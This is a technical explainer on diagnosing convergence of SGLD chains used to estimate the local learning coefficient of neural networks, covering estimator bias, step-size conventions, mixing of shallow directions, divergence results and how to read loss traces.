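# Convergence diagnostics for SGLD chains that estimate the local learning coefficient

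## What is sampled, and how does a chain become an estimate?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate a neural network's loss is around a particular set of weights. A minimum of the loss is degenerate if the weights can move away from it in some directions with little or no rise in loss. If two networks have the same number of weights, the one with the lower LLC has a larger region of low loss around its minimum, and in that sense it is simpler.

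The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023; published at AISTATS 2025) adapts it to the neighbourhood of a single trained network and estimates it using stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a random walk through the weights that starts at the trained network. The estimate is calculated from the average loss along the walk.

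An SGLD chain can stop too early or settle into a slightly wrong distribution, and the final estimate looks equally plausible either way. Existing convergence proofs offer little assurance. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) reviews them and shows that their assumptions fail for deep linear networks, which are about the simplest networks with degenerate minima. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) adds that convergence is hard to measure when the true value is unknown, as it usually is. Evidence of convergence therefore has to come mostly from the chains themselves.

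### The LLC as a rate of shrinking volume

Take a minimum w* and a small tolerance δ, and collect all nearby weights whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than δ. Call the volume of this set V(δ). As δ goes to zero the volume shrinks, and the LLC, written λ, is the exponent that governs how fast:

V(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ · (log 1/δ)^(k−1)

The constant c does not affect λ. The multiplicity k is a whole number, and in the simplest cases it is 1 and the logarithm disappears. At a non-degenerate minimum with d weights, the loss is locally quadratic and λ = d/2, while degeneracy makes λ smaller.

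For the one-weight loss u², the condition u² < δ holds on an interval of length 2√δ. Dividing δ by 100 therefore divides the length by 10. The exponent of δ is 1/2, which is d/2 for d = 1.

The two-weight loss u²v² is zero along both axes, so its minimum at the origin is degenerate. Inside the square where u and v both run from −1 to 1, the area with u²v² < δ is 4√δ · (1 + ½ log 1/δ). The exponent is again 1/2, half of the d/2 = 1 that a two-weight bowl would have, and the multiplicity is 2. Because of the logarithm, a measurement of the exponent at a realistic tolerance δ would be too low, and this error shrinks slowly as δ decreases. When δ falls from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴, the area shrinks by a factor of 5.9, where the exponent alone would give 10. Between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹², the factor is still only 8.4.

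### The distribution and the estimator

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with a million dimensions. The estimator gets at the exponent through an average. It uses the localized posterior, a probability distribution over weights with density proportional to

exp( −nβ L(w) − (γ/2) |w − w*|² )

L(w) is the loss averaged over the n training examples. The factor nβ sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss; β is an inverse temperature, and the standard choice is β = 1/log n, so that a million examples give nβ ≈ 72,400. The second term is a pull back towards w* with strength γ, which keeps the distribution local. The estimate is

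λ̂ = nβ · ( average of L(w) under the localized posterior − L(w*) )

L(w*) is the baseline loss.

Multiplying the posterior average of the excess loss by nβ gives λ if the volume of weights with excess loss below ℓ grows as ℓ^λ. The volume at excess loss close to ℓ is then proportional to ℓ^(λ−1), and the posterior multiplies this by exp(−nβℓ), so the average of ℓ is λ/(nβ). For the loss u² without the pull, the posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ), so the average loss is 1/(2nβ) and the estimate is exactly 1/2 at any nβ.

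The theory behind the estimator holds for large n, since the bias in Watanabe's theorem, which Hitchcock and Hoogland restate, vanishes only as n goes to infinity. The theory also assumes a bounded neighbourhood with a hard edge, whereas in practice the chain is subject to a soft Gaussian pull. Lau and colleagues conjecture that this pull yields the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ.

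At finite nβ the gap can be sizeable. For the loss u²v², Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, integrated the localized posterior numerically at nβ = 10⁴ and γ = 0.25, with the pull centred slightly off the minimum, and found 0.4296 instead of 0.5. This calculation used no sampler, so a perfect chain would also return 0.43. Cai's approximation for a centred pull puts the shortfall at roughly 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.58), so nβ would have to reach about 10⁴¹ before the shortfall fell to 0.01. A convergence check can therefore establish at most that a chain has found the average under the localized posterior at the chosen nβ and γ.

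The estimator also assumes that w* is a local minimum. If training has not reached one, the estimate can be negative, as *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) warns. Cai found this in small image classifiers after one pass through their training data, where the estimates averaged −3,161.

### The SGLD update, term by term

SGLD produces weights that follow the localized posterior approximately. From the current weights w it computes the next weights w′ as

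w′ = w − (ε/2) · [ nβ ∇L_m(w) + γ (w − w*) ] + noise

- ∇L_m(w) is the gradient of the loss on a mini-batch, a random handful of m training examples. This term moves the weights downhill, as in ordinary training, with an effective learning rate of εnβ/2.
- γ(w − w*) is the pull. It grows with the distance from w*.
- The noise is a fresh Gaussian draw for every weight at every step, with mean zero and variance ε, hence standard deviation √ε.

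The step size ε appears in both the drift and the noise, and the balance between them makes the chain sample a distribution rather than settle at a minimum, as plain gradient descent would. If the noise were twice as large for the same drift, the chain would sample a wider, higher-temperature distribution, and the estimate would be wrong however long the chain ran.

For deep linear networks of about a million weights, Lau and colleagues used n = 10⁶, m = 500, γ = 1 and ε = 5 × 10⁻⁸. The effective learning rate is then about 0.0018, and the noise moves each weight by about 0.0002 per step. Each step, the pull toward w* shrinks the distance to it by a fraction of only 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, so in directions where the loss is flat, the pull would take tens of millions of steps to have a noticeable effect.

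*Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) introduced the update without a pull towards a starting point, and with a step size ε that shrinks towards zero as the chain runs. The random choice of mini-batch adds noise to the gradient, which contributes a variance of (ε/2)² times the variance of the scaled gradient, on top of the intended ε. Because this extra variance shrinks with ε² and the intended variance with ε, the extra variance becomes negligible as the step size vanishes. LLC estimation keeps ε fixed, so the extra variance never goes away.

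### Conventions that differ by factors of two

The same algorithm appears with different constants in different papers, so a step size copied from one paper into another's formula can be off by a factor of two. The table converts the main variants to the ε and γ used in the update above and in all later formulas and settings.

| Source | Factor on the loss gradient | Noise variance | Pull in the exponent | Translation |
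|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, sampler | (ε/2) nβ | ε | γ/2 · distance² | none needed |
| Lau and colleagues, acceptance formula | step × nβ | 2 × step | omitted | ε = 2 × step |
| Cai | η nβ | 2η | distance²/(2h²) | ε = 2η, γ = 1/h² |

The second row describes a mismatch within a single paper that is easy to miss. Lau and colleagues recommend checking the step size with a formula from another sampler. That formula assumes noise of variance 2ε, but their own sampler injects noise of variance ε, so the check should use half the SGLD step size.

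The symbol γ is the radius of a ball around w* in the idealized estimator but the strength of the pull toward w* in the practical one, so increasing it widens the neighbourhood in the first case and narrows it in the second. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the pull by its variance, σ² = 1/γ. That paper and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) also use preconditioned SGLD, which adapts the step size to each weight, so their nominal ε is not comparable with that of the plain update.

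The largest discrepancy concerns nβ. Many researchers run the estimator through devinterp, a software library from the research organisation Timaeus. The documentation of its *devinterp.optim package* gives the default nβ as the batch size divided by its logarithm, instead of n/log n. For batches of 500, the default is about 80, roughly 900 times smaller than the 72,400 that n/log n gives for a million examples. The two settings sample very different distributions, so their estimates may differ even if both chains sample correctly.

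### From trained weights to a number

A full run goes as follows.

1. Choose nβ, γ, ε and m, and compute the baseline loss L(w*) on the data.
2. Start a chain at w*.
3. Draw a mini-batch and compute its loss and gradient at the current weights. Record the loss.
4. Apply the SGLD update.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the chosen number of steps. Run further chains in the same way, all from w* but with fresh random numbers.
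6. Discard the early steps of each chain, the burn-in, and average the recorded losses over all remaining draws and all chains.
7. Subtract the baseline loss and multiply by nβ.

The loss trace is the sequence of recorded losses, and a draw is a step whose loss is included in the average. For a language model with 3.4 million weights, Lau and colleagues ran 20 chains with 200 draws each.

The estimator requires the loss on all n examples at every draw, but step 3 uses the mini-batch loss because the gradient computation already produces it. A chain then takes about as much compute as the same number of ordinary training steps. Using the mini-batch loss adds observation noise, since the recorded loss would vary from one mini-batch to the next even if the weights were fixed. This noise largely averages out over the draws.

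Mini-batch noise in the baseline does not average out, because the baseline enters the estimate only once per chain. Lau and colleagues compute the baseline on the whole dataset. Hitchcock and Hoogland write it as the loss on the chain's first mini-batch, which takes less compute but can be much less accurate. Suppose the losses of single examples have a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean over 500 of them then has a standard deviation of about 0.0045, which at nβ = 72,400 shifts the estimate by about 320 in either direction. More draws from the same chain would not reduce that error.

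### How nβ magnifies small errors

The estimate multiplies any error in the average loss or the baseline by nβ. At nβ = 10⁴, an error of 0.001, too small to see on most training curves, becomes an error of 10. Cai encountered this problem with the losses u² and u²v², which both have an LLC of 1/2. With the lowest noisy loss recorded by the chain as the baseline, Cai got estimates of about 11 for both, because the minimum of many noisy readings lies below the true minimum, in this case by roughly 0.001.

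How much such an error matters depends on its size relative to the excess loss, λ/(nβ), so at a given nβ it matters less when the LLC is larger. For an image classifier with 1.9 million weights, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, Lau and colleagues report estimates on the order of 1,000. The standard nβ for that dataset is about 5,450, so the chain's average loss is around 0.18 above the baseline, and an error of 0.001 changes the estimate by about half a percent.

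### Three ways for the chain to be wrong

Suppose w* is a minimum and the baseline is accurate. Three errors remain, and they need different remedies. All three appear even in a very simple chain, on the loss u² with exact gradients, no pull toward w*, nβ = 10⁴ and ε = 10⁻⁵. With these values, each update multiplies u by 0.9 and adds noise.

The chain starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero, and needs time to spread out, so an average that includes the early steps is too low. In the toy chain, the expected value of nβ times the excess loss is 0.10 after one step, 0.34 after five and 0.52 after twenty. The same holds in real networks, where Lau and colleagues warn that too few steps, or steps that are too small, lead to underestimates. Longer chains and a longer burn-in correct this.

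**The average is taken over finitely many correlated draws.** Once the toy chain has settled, nβ times the loss still fluctuates from draw to draw, with a standard deviation of about 0.74. Because neighbouring draws are correlated, a thousand of them are equivalent to only about 105 independent ones, and their average has a random error of about 0.07. Observation noise adds to this error. In Cai's experiments, each reading of the loss carried artificial noise with a standard deviation of 0.002. Multiplying by nβ raises that to 20, forty times the quantity to be estimated, and averaging a thousand readings with independent noise still leaves an error of 0.6. This random error is roughly as likely to be positive as negative, and it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws.

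**Stationary bias** occurs when the chain settles into the wrong distribution. SGLD with a fixed step size ε does not sample the localized posterior exactly, partly because it takes finite steps where the theory assumes continuous motion, and partly because mini-batches add noise to the gradient. The toy chain uses exact gradients, so its bias comes only from the finite steps. Its long-run average is 0.526, the value Cai derives for this setting, whereas the exact posterior gives 0.5. Running the chain ten times longer, or running ten more chains, would only estimate 0.526 more precisely. Only a smaller ε brings the average closer to 0.5, but it also slows the spread from w*. At half the step size, the toy chain needs about twice as many steps to settle.

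## What does it mean for a localized chain to have mixed?

A chain has mixed when its averages no longer depend on where it started. For LLC estimation, this could mean that the average loss along the chain has stopped changing, that the chain has visited each region around w* roughly in proportion to its probability under the localized posterior, or that it has explored the whole posterior, which is the distribution over all weights without the pull towards w*.

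LLC estimation requires at least that the chain's loss has levelled off, because otherwise the estimate depends on when the chain ends. The theory also assumes that the chain has explored the localized posterior, since the estimator is an average over that distribution. A chain confined to a small part of the localized posterior can have a steady average loss that differs from the true average over it.

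A localized chain is not expected to explore the whole posterior. Swapping two hidden units and their weights leaves a network's output unchanged, so a single layer of 512 units has 512! equivalent arrangements, more than 10^1,166. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes global sampling as far harder for large models, because the sampler first has to find the global minima. Even if a chain did explore the whole posterior, its average would estimate the learning coefficient of the whole model, whereas the LLC is specific to w*.

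### How long one direction takes to settle

The calculations from here up to the discussion of convergence theory follow from the SGLD update, not from the cited papers. They assume exact gradients.

Near a non-degenerate minimum, the loss is approximately a sum of parabolas, one for each of d perpendicular directions. Let u be the displacement from w* in one of these directions, with loss (h/2)u², where h is the curvature. The SGLD update becomes

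u′ = r·u + noise, with r = 1 − (ε/2)(nβh + γ)

The noise has variance ε, so each step multiplies the variance of u by r² and then adds ε. Starting from zero, the variance after k steps is

ε · (1 + r² + r⁴ + … + r^(2k−2)) = ε/(1 − r²) · (1 − r^(2k))

The factor ε/(1 − r²) is the stationary variance, the value that the variance approaches in the long run. The share of it that the chain has reached after k steps is therefore 1 − r^(2k). To come within 1%, the chain needs about 2.3/(1 − r) steps:

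- at r = 0.9, about 22 steps
- at r = 0.999, about 2,300 steps
- at r = 0.99999, about 230,000 steps

The toy chain on u² from the previous section had r = 0.9. With the same step size and a negligible pull, a direction whose curvature is 10,000 times smaller has r = 0.99999.

The shallow direction matters just as much to the estimate. A direction contributes nβ · (h/2) times its variance. For small steps, the stationary variance is close to 1/(nβh + γ), so the settled contribution is

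½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

A direction's contribution to the estimate is close to ½ whenever nβh is much larger than γ, because a shallow direction's larger variance offsets its lower curvature. A chain that stops after 1,000 steps captures the full ½ from the direction with r = 0.9 but only about 2% of the ½ from the direction with r = 0.99999.

A larger step size speeds up mixing in every direction, but if (ε/2)(nβh + γ) exceeds 2 in the steepest direction, r falls below −1 there and the chain diverges. The steepest direction therefore limits ε, and the shallowest determines how many steps the chain needs. If ε gives r = 0.9 in the steepest direction, the number of steps is about 23 times the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The per-weight step sizes of preconditioned SGLD are meant to reduce this ratio.

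### Why there may be no clear plateau

A network's directions have many different curvatures, so they settle at different times. Suppose there are 1,000 directions, with curvatures spread evenly on a logarithmic scale so that 1 − r runs from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻⁶. That puts 200 directions in each factor of ten. After k steps, directions where 1 − r is well above 1/(2k) have settled, and directions where it is well below have hardly begun. Each tenfold increase in k lets about 200 more directions settle, and each adds ½ to the estimate.

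| Steps | Expected estimate at that step |
|---|---|
| 100 | 155 |
| 1,000 | 255 |
| 10,000 | 354 |
| 100,000 | 447 |
| 1,000,000 | 498 |
| no limit | 500 |

(These figures leave out a bias of about 2 from the finite step size.)

The average loss therefore rises roughly with the logarithm of the step count until the slowest directions settle. Plotted on linear axes, this curve rises steeply and then appears to flatten. Between steps 5,000 and 10,000 it gains only about 30, less than a tenth of its value, which observation noise can easily hide. But at step 10,000 the estimate is still almost 150 below its limit.

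Real networks may not have curvatures spread this evenly. If there is a gap between the steep and shallow directions, the loss plateaus and then rises again once the shallow directions begin to contribute. A chain that ends on the plateau would not show the second rise.

### What 4,000 steps cover

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used ε = 0.00005, γ = 0.01, nβ = 30 and chains of 4,000 steps for a transformer with 2.65 million weights. The table shows how far a chain with these settings gets in directions of different curvature.

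| Curvature h | Steps to come within 1% | Share of stationary variance at step 4,000 | Contribution to the estimate at step 4,000 | Contribution under the localized posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 310 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3,100 | 99.8% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 31,000 | 45% | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 300,000 | 6% | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| 0.001 | 2.3 million | 0.8% | 0.003 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 9.2 million | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |

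In a flat direction (h = 0), only the pull holds the chain back, and over 4,000 steps its effect is negligible. The chain performs a random walk whose variance grows by ε per step, to 4,000 × 0.00005 = 0.2. Its typical distance from w* is the square root of that, about 0.45. The localized posterior has a standard deviation of 1/√γ = 10 in the same direction, so the chain covers about a twentieth of the width and would need millions of steps to fill the rest. (The update that Carroll and colleagues print has only half the pull that their posterior implies. Taken literally, it would widen the 10 to 14.)

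At these settings, the chain stays local mostly because it is short, with little contribution from the pull. Stopping after 4,000 steps confines the chain along a flat direction about as tightly as a pull of strength 1/0.2 = 5 would confine a settled chain, and that is 500 times the nominal γ of 0.01. Lowering γ to 0.001 would change the distance travelled by less than 0.1%. Finding the same estimate across such a range of γ is therefore no evidence that the chain has explored the localized posterior.

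Other published settings leave a similar gap between the distance a chain travels and the width of the localized posterior. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran chains of 50,000 steps with γ = 1 on deep linear networks, trying a range of step sizes. At ε = 5 × 10⁻⁸, which Lau and colleagues used for such networks, a chain of that length would travel 0.05 along a flat direction, where the localized posterior has a standard deviation of 1.

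It may be better that the chains don't fill these distributions. For a layer with 512 inputs, PyTorch's default initialisation draws weights between −0.044 and 0.044. A displacement of 0.45 is about ten times the maximum initial weight, and a distribution with a standard deviation of 10 is hardly local on that scale.

### When the unexplored part matters

If the loss stays flat however far the chain moves in some direction, exploring further in that direction doesn't change the average loss. Hitchcock and Hoogland give the example of a dead ReLU, a hidden unit that outputs zero on all of the data. The network multiplies the unit's outgoing weights by zero, so the loss is the same whether such a weight has moved by 0.45 or by 10. As long as the unit stays inactive, a chain can get the average loss right here without having explored the localized posterior.

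The unexplored part matters if the loss bends upwards further out. For example, the loss 0.01u⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum and an LLC of 1/4. At nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, the localized posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.8 and gives an estimate very close to 0.25. A chain with Carroll and colleagues' settings has spread to only about 0.45 by step 4,000, where the expected estimate is about 0.03, and would need tens of thousands of steps to settle. The shallow parabolas in the table have the same problem. With h = 0.01, the direction is non-degenerate and adds ½ to the true LLC, but it adds little more than a flat direction would to a short chain's estimate.

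In other cases, exploring further takes the estimate away from the LLC of w*. The loss u²v⁴ is zero along both axes. Near the point u = 0, v = 1 it behaves like u², so the LLC there is 1/2, but the LLC is 1/4 at the origin, one unit away along the line u = 0. A chain that fully explored a localized posterior with a standard deviation of 10 would average over the regions around both points. Watanabe's theorem, as Hitchcock and Hoogland restate it, excludes this case by assuming a neighbourhood in which no point of equal loss has a lower coefficient than w*. A weak pull from a small γ does not enforce that assumption, but a chain that travels only 0.45 comes closer to satisfying it.

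Many studies use the LLC mainly to compare networks, or checkpoints of one network during training. If two checkpoints have about the same number of slow directions, short chains underestimate the LLC of both by about the same amount, so the estimated difference is still about right. The errors do not cancel if training turns steep directions into shallow ones. The short-chain estimate would then fall even though the directions still have some curvature and the true coefficient has not changed.

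### Where convergence theory stops

A longer chain helps only if it converges to something close to the localized posterior. If the gradients are exact, the SGLD update becomes a continuous process called the Langevin diffusion as the step size goes to zero. Under fairly mild conditions, the long-run distribution of this diffusion is the localized posterior. With exact gradients and a fixed step size, SGLD is the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, called "unadjusted" because it has no accept-or-reject step to correct for the finite step size.

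Roberts and Tweedie (1996), in *Exponential convergence of Langevin distributions and their discrete approximations*, proved that the discrete chain may fail to converge even when the diffusion converges. Adding the accept-or-reject step only partly fixes this, as the corrected chain can still fail to converge exponentially fast where the diffusion does. *An Adaptive Euler-Maruyama Scheme for SDEs* attributes failures of the uncorrected chain to the loss of a stabilising effect, since the drift brings the process back from far away in continuous time but may not when applied in finite steps.

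The loss u⁴ shows how this happens. Without the pull towards w*, each update multiplies u by 1 − 2εnβu² and then adds noise. At nβ = 10⁴ and ε = 10⁻⁵, this factor drops below −1 when |u| exceeds about 3.2, so the chain overshoots the minimum and lands further from it. Ignoring the noise, a chain at u = 4 goes to −8.8, then to 127, then to about −414,000. With a quadratic loss, the factor is the same everywhere, so a step size that is stable near the minimum is stable at any distance. The pull towards w* does not help with u⁴, because it adds to a drift that is already too strong.

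In *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method*, Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden (2009) proved a general divergence result for one-dimensional processes. Their main example has the drift −x³, which corresponds to a quartic minimum. Over a fixed time span, the expected size of the simulated value goes to infinity as the step size shrinks, even though that of the exact process is finite. They also cite a 2002 result by Mattingly, Stuart and Higham that, in the same example with a fixed step size and an unlimited number of steps, the simulated path has a positive probability of running off to infinity.

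Hutzenthaler and colleagues prove that the unadjusted algorithm diverges if the gradient grows like x raised to a power above one, and they note that x log x grows too slowly for their proof. Hitchcock and Hoogland's summary, that the algorithm diverges if the gradient grows any faster than linearly, is therefore slightly too strong. The difference doesn't matter for polynomial losses.

These theorems are less alarming for a single chain than they sound, because the infinite expectations come from extremely rare events. In the u⁴ example, the posterior density at a distance of 3.2 is about e^1,000,000 times lower than at the minimum, so a chain that starts at the minimum will in practice never get there. Hutzenthaler and Jentzen (2009) proved in *Convergence of the stochastic Euler scheme for locally Lipschitz coefficients* that averages over simulated runs converge for a large class of such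 processes if the number of runs grows with the square of the number of time steps. For the −x³ example, runs of 512 steps gave an average of 0.4537, compared with a reference value of 0.4529. But the proof covers one dimension and a fixed time span, while an LLC chain can move through millions of dimensions with a step size that never shrinks.

Averages can also be badly wrong with no visible divergence. Hutzenthaler and colleagues simulated a process with cubic drift and noise proportional to the variable. At one noise level, ten averages over 100,000 runs each fell between 0.67 and 0.73, but the correct value was about 1.24. At the next higher level, five of the ten averages broke down numerically. The example does not apply directly to SGLD because the noise that SGLD injects does not grow with the weights, although mini-batch noise can.

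Degenerate minima can also make unstable regions easier to reach. The loss u²v² from the previous section is that of a two-layer linear network with one weight per layer, trained to output zero. Along the v axis, only the pull keeps the chain from drifting outwards, while the curvature across the axis grows as 2v². If the pull is negligible, each update multiplies u by 1 − εnβv². This factor drops below −1, and the update becomes unstable, once v is more than √(2/(εnβ)) from the origin. With the settings of Carroll and colleagues, this distance is about 37, where the localized posterior has very little probability mass. With a step size ten times larger, it would be about 12, not much more than one standard deviation of the Gaussian that the pull corresponds to.

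Larger deep linear networks have the same structure. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that with N layers the loss is, with probability one, a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights. The gradient therefore grows linearly only for a single layer, which is also the only case without degenerate minima. With two or more layers, the gradient violates the usual assumption in SGLD convergence proofs, that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. It also violates a less common alternative, which limits how fast it can grow. By contrast, *On the Convergence of Langevin Monte Carlo* describes a much stronger result for smooth losses that satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality. The inequality makes the diffusion approach its target exponentially fast, and together with smoothness it guarantees that the discrete chain converges fast too. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*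 acknowledges that using mini-batches also gives up formal guarantees of unbiased sampling.

SGLD nevertheless recovers known coefficients of deep linear networks in some settings, and Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem. They think convergence could be proved on a bounded region, where the gradient cannot grow without limit. Such a proof would not explain their own results, because a Gaussian pull sets no boundary. For them, a central question is what determines a chain's "effective support", the region it covers in practice. The random-walk calculation gives a partial answer for flat directions. In k steps the chain covers a distance of about √(εk), almost regardless of γ, until k approaches 1/(εγ), which is two million with Carroll and colleagues' settings.

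## What can be read from a loss trace?

Without a convergence proof, researchers usually look first at the loss trace. It fluctuates because of both weight movement and observation noise.

Subtracting the baseline from the loss trace and multiplying by nβ gives the scaled excess loss, whose average over the draws is the estimate. If the chain has settled around a minimum, the volume argument behind the estimator implies that the scaled excess loss roughly follows a gamma distribution with mean and variance both equal to λ. Its trace should therefore form a band of predictable height and width. For λ = 1,000, the movement of the weights should make this trace fluctuate around 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 32. Observation noise widens the band, often by far more than that.

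### Common shapes

| Shape of the trace | Usual causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from the baseline to a level band | The chain has spread out, at least in the steeper directions | Run a chain several times longer and compare the height of the band |
| Keeps rising | Shallow directions are still settling | Plot the loss against the logarithm of the step count, then lengthen the chain |
| Falls below the baseline | w* is not a minimum, the chain has found a lower region, or the baseline is too high | Compute the loss and gradient at w* on the full dataset |
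| Shows isolated spikes | An unusual mini-batch, or a sudden jump in the weights | Evaluate the same weights on other mini-batches |
| Grows without limit or turns into NaN ("not a number") | The step size is too large for the steepest direction | Lower ε and lengthen the chain to compensate |
| One chain runs apart from the rest | That chain is in another region, or its baseline is off | Compare raw losses instead of estimates, then start more chains |

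If a trace keeps rising, it matters whether the rise is slowing down. Around a parabolic minimum with a stable step size, the expected loss rises less at each step than at the one before, because the contribution from each direction grows more slowly as that direction settles. This holds even where a logarithmic plot shows a second climb. If the rise per step increases instead, the chain has reached a region where the loss is steeper or has become unstable, and a longer run won't fix either problem.

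A spike from an unusual mini-batch normally lasts for one draw, since the next draw uses different examples. A spike in the true loss takes longer to fade. In a direction with r = 0.9, the excess loss is multiplied by 0.81 at each step, so it takes about 11 steps to fall to a tenth of its initial value. Both kinds of spike can occur together, because a mini-batch with a high loss often also has a large gradient, which pushes the weights away.

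Instability on a quadratic loss appears as exponential growth in the trace. At r = −1.1, each step takes the chain to the other side of the minimum and 10% farther away, so the loss grows by 21% per step and its trace is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Divergence is more abrupt on steeper losses. In the u⁴ example from the previous section, a chain that starts at u = 4 exceeds the range of 32-bit numbers on its fourth step. In such cases, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, gradually lowering ε, and lengthening the chain so that its trace still levels off.

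A chain's curve may also differ from the others only because of its baseline. With Hitchcock and Hoogland's first-mini-batch baseline, one unusual mini-batch can shift a chain's whole curve, even though its raw losses still overlap with those of the other chains. If the raw losses differ too, the chain has moved to a different region of parameter space, and running more chains will show how often this happens. Deleting the outlying chain without knowing the cause makes the chains look more consistent than they are.

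### The running estimate and its companion traces

Researchers often plot the estimate itself against the number of SGLD steps. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, call this curve an LLC trace and use it to calibrate the estimator. The curve's value at step k is nβ times the difference between the average of the first k losses and the baseline.

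The running average is much smoother than the loss trace, but it lags behind. In a direction with r = 0.999, the expected loss comes within 1% of its long-run value after about 2,300 steps, when the running average is still about 22% too low. The running average also flattens whether or not the chain has settled, because each new draw has a smaller effect on a longer average. In the previous section's example with 1,000 directions, the expected estimate at step 10,000 was 354 and still rising, while the running average would be about 310. Averages over separate blocks of steps also smooth out noise, but they don't include early losses in later blocks.

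The first version of the devinterp library could record several other quantities during a run. Its documentation, Timaeus' *devinterp.slt package*, lists each as a callback, a routine that the sampler calls at every draw.

- **Gradient norm.** If w* is a minimum, the full-data gradient there is zero, and the norm recorded at the start comes entirely from mini-batch noise. A large rise from that level means the chain has moved onto steeper ground, and it can precede a runaway loss.
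- **Noise norm.** The injected noise has variance ε per weight, so its norm should stay very close to √(dε) for d weights. With 2.65 million weights and ε = 0.00005, that is about 11.5. A value of 16.3 would mean that the code uses a variance of 2ε, the mismatch of conventions described earlier.
- **Weight norm.** In flat directions, the random walk adds about ε per weight to the squared norm at each step. The norm doesn't measure distance from w*, though, and the weights can move a long way while it stays the same.
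- **Share of steps below the baseline.** With little observation noise, this share should be near zero at a minimum with a large LLC. With a lot of noise it approaches one half even if the chain is fine. In Cai's toy experiment, the noise in a single reading was forty times the expected excess loss, so about 49% of single readings would fall below the true minimum.

The share of negative steps also depends on how accurate the baseline is. If the user doesn't supply one, this version averages the loss at w* over as many mini-batches as there are chains. In the earlier example, with mini-batches of 500 and nβ = 72,400, averaging over ten mini-batches instead of one reduces the baseline's typical error from about 320 to about 100 in the units of the estimate. That error can still push much of a trace below zero when the LLC is small.

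According to Timaeus' *DevInterp*, version 2.0 of the library replaces the callbacks, and its main LLC function returns the loss of every chain at every step, including burn-in. A user can calculate the running estimate, block averages and the share of negative steps from these losses, but not the norms, which require the weights, gradients and noise.

When a trace looks bad, the next step is usually to try other settings. A tool in Timaeus' *devinterp* package automates this for the first version. By default it runs the estimator for eight step sizes ε between 10⁻⁶ and 0.01, combined with eight inverse temperatures, and plots the average of the last 50 steps of each run. The number of steps a chain needs is inversely proportional to ε, so it varies by a factor of 10,000 across this range. If all the chains have the same length, those with the smallest step sizes may not have settled, and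 the user has to look at their traces to find out. The package's developers, van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), call LLC estimation "currently more of an art than a science" in *DevInterp*.

### Why estimates turn negative

If w* is not a minimum, even a perfect sampler can give a negative estimate, as Cai shows using a loss with no curvature at all. Let x be the displacement from w* and g the gradient at w*, so that the loss is L(w*) + g·x. The localized posterior is then proportional to

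exp( −nβ g·x − (γ/2)|x|² )

Completing the square turns this into a Gaussian with variance 1/γ in each direction, centred at x = −nβg/γ. The downhill slope shifts the centre until the pull towards w* balances it. At the centre the loss is lower than at w* by nβ|g|²/γ, which is also the average drop since the loss is linear. Multiplying by nβ gives the estimate

λ̂ = −(nβ)² |g|² / γ

With nβ = 30, γ = 0.01 and a gradient of length 0.1, the estimate is −900. Halving γ would double it, because a weaker pull lets the distribution move further down the slope.

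A short chain covers only a fraction of that distance, about εγk/2 after k steps as long as this fraction is small. For the 4,000-step chains of Carroll and colleagues, the fraction is a thousandth, so the expected scaled loss at the last step would be −0.9 instead of −900. The trace would fall in a nearly straight line with no sign of levelling off.

No ordinary training loss falls forever, so the linear formula can greatly exaggerate the size of the effect. For a parabola with curvature h and a negligible pull, the estimate is

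½ − nβ · g²/(2h)

where g²/(2h) is the height of w* above the bottom. Cai's chains on u²v² provide an example with a degenerate minimum. They start at u = v = 0.2, where the loss is 0.0016, or 16 after scaling. Under the localized posterior the scaled loss averages 0.43, so using the loss at the starting point as the baseline would give 0.43 − 16 = −15.6. The linear formula would give about −205,000, because it assumes that the slope continues for hundreds of units.

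Cai also measured real networks throughout training. He trained five small classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and ran five chains from each saved checkpoint with nβ = 10⁴. The average estimates below use the checkpoint's own loss as the baseline.

| Epoch | Training loss | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.303 | −15,513 |
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 |
| 8 | 0.249 | −3.3 |
| 9 | 0.236 | 14.8 |
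| 40 | 0.070 | 253 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 |

At epoch 1, an estimate of −3,161 means the chains' average loss was about 0.48, which is 0.32 below the checkpoint's. Ordinary training reached 0.44 one epoch later, so the chains were in effect continuing the training.

The estimate becomes positive between epochs 8 and 9, but the networks were still far from a minimum, since their training loss later fell to less than a tenth of its value at epoch 9. A positive estimate can still include a large negative contribution from the slope, so some of the later rise to 373 may come from that contribution shrinking rather than from the networks becoming less degenerate.

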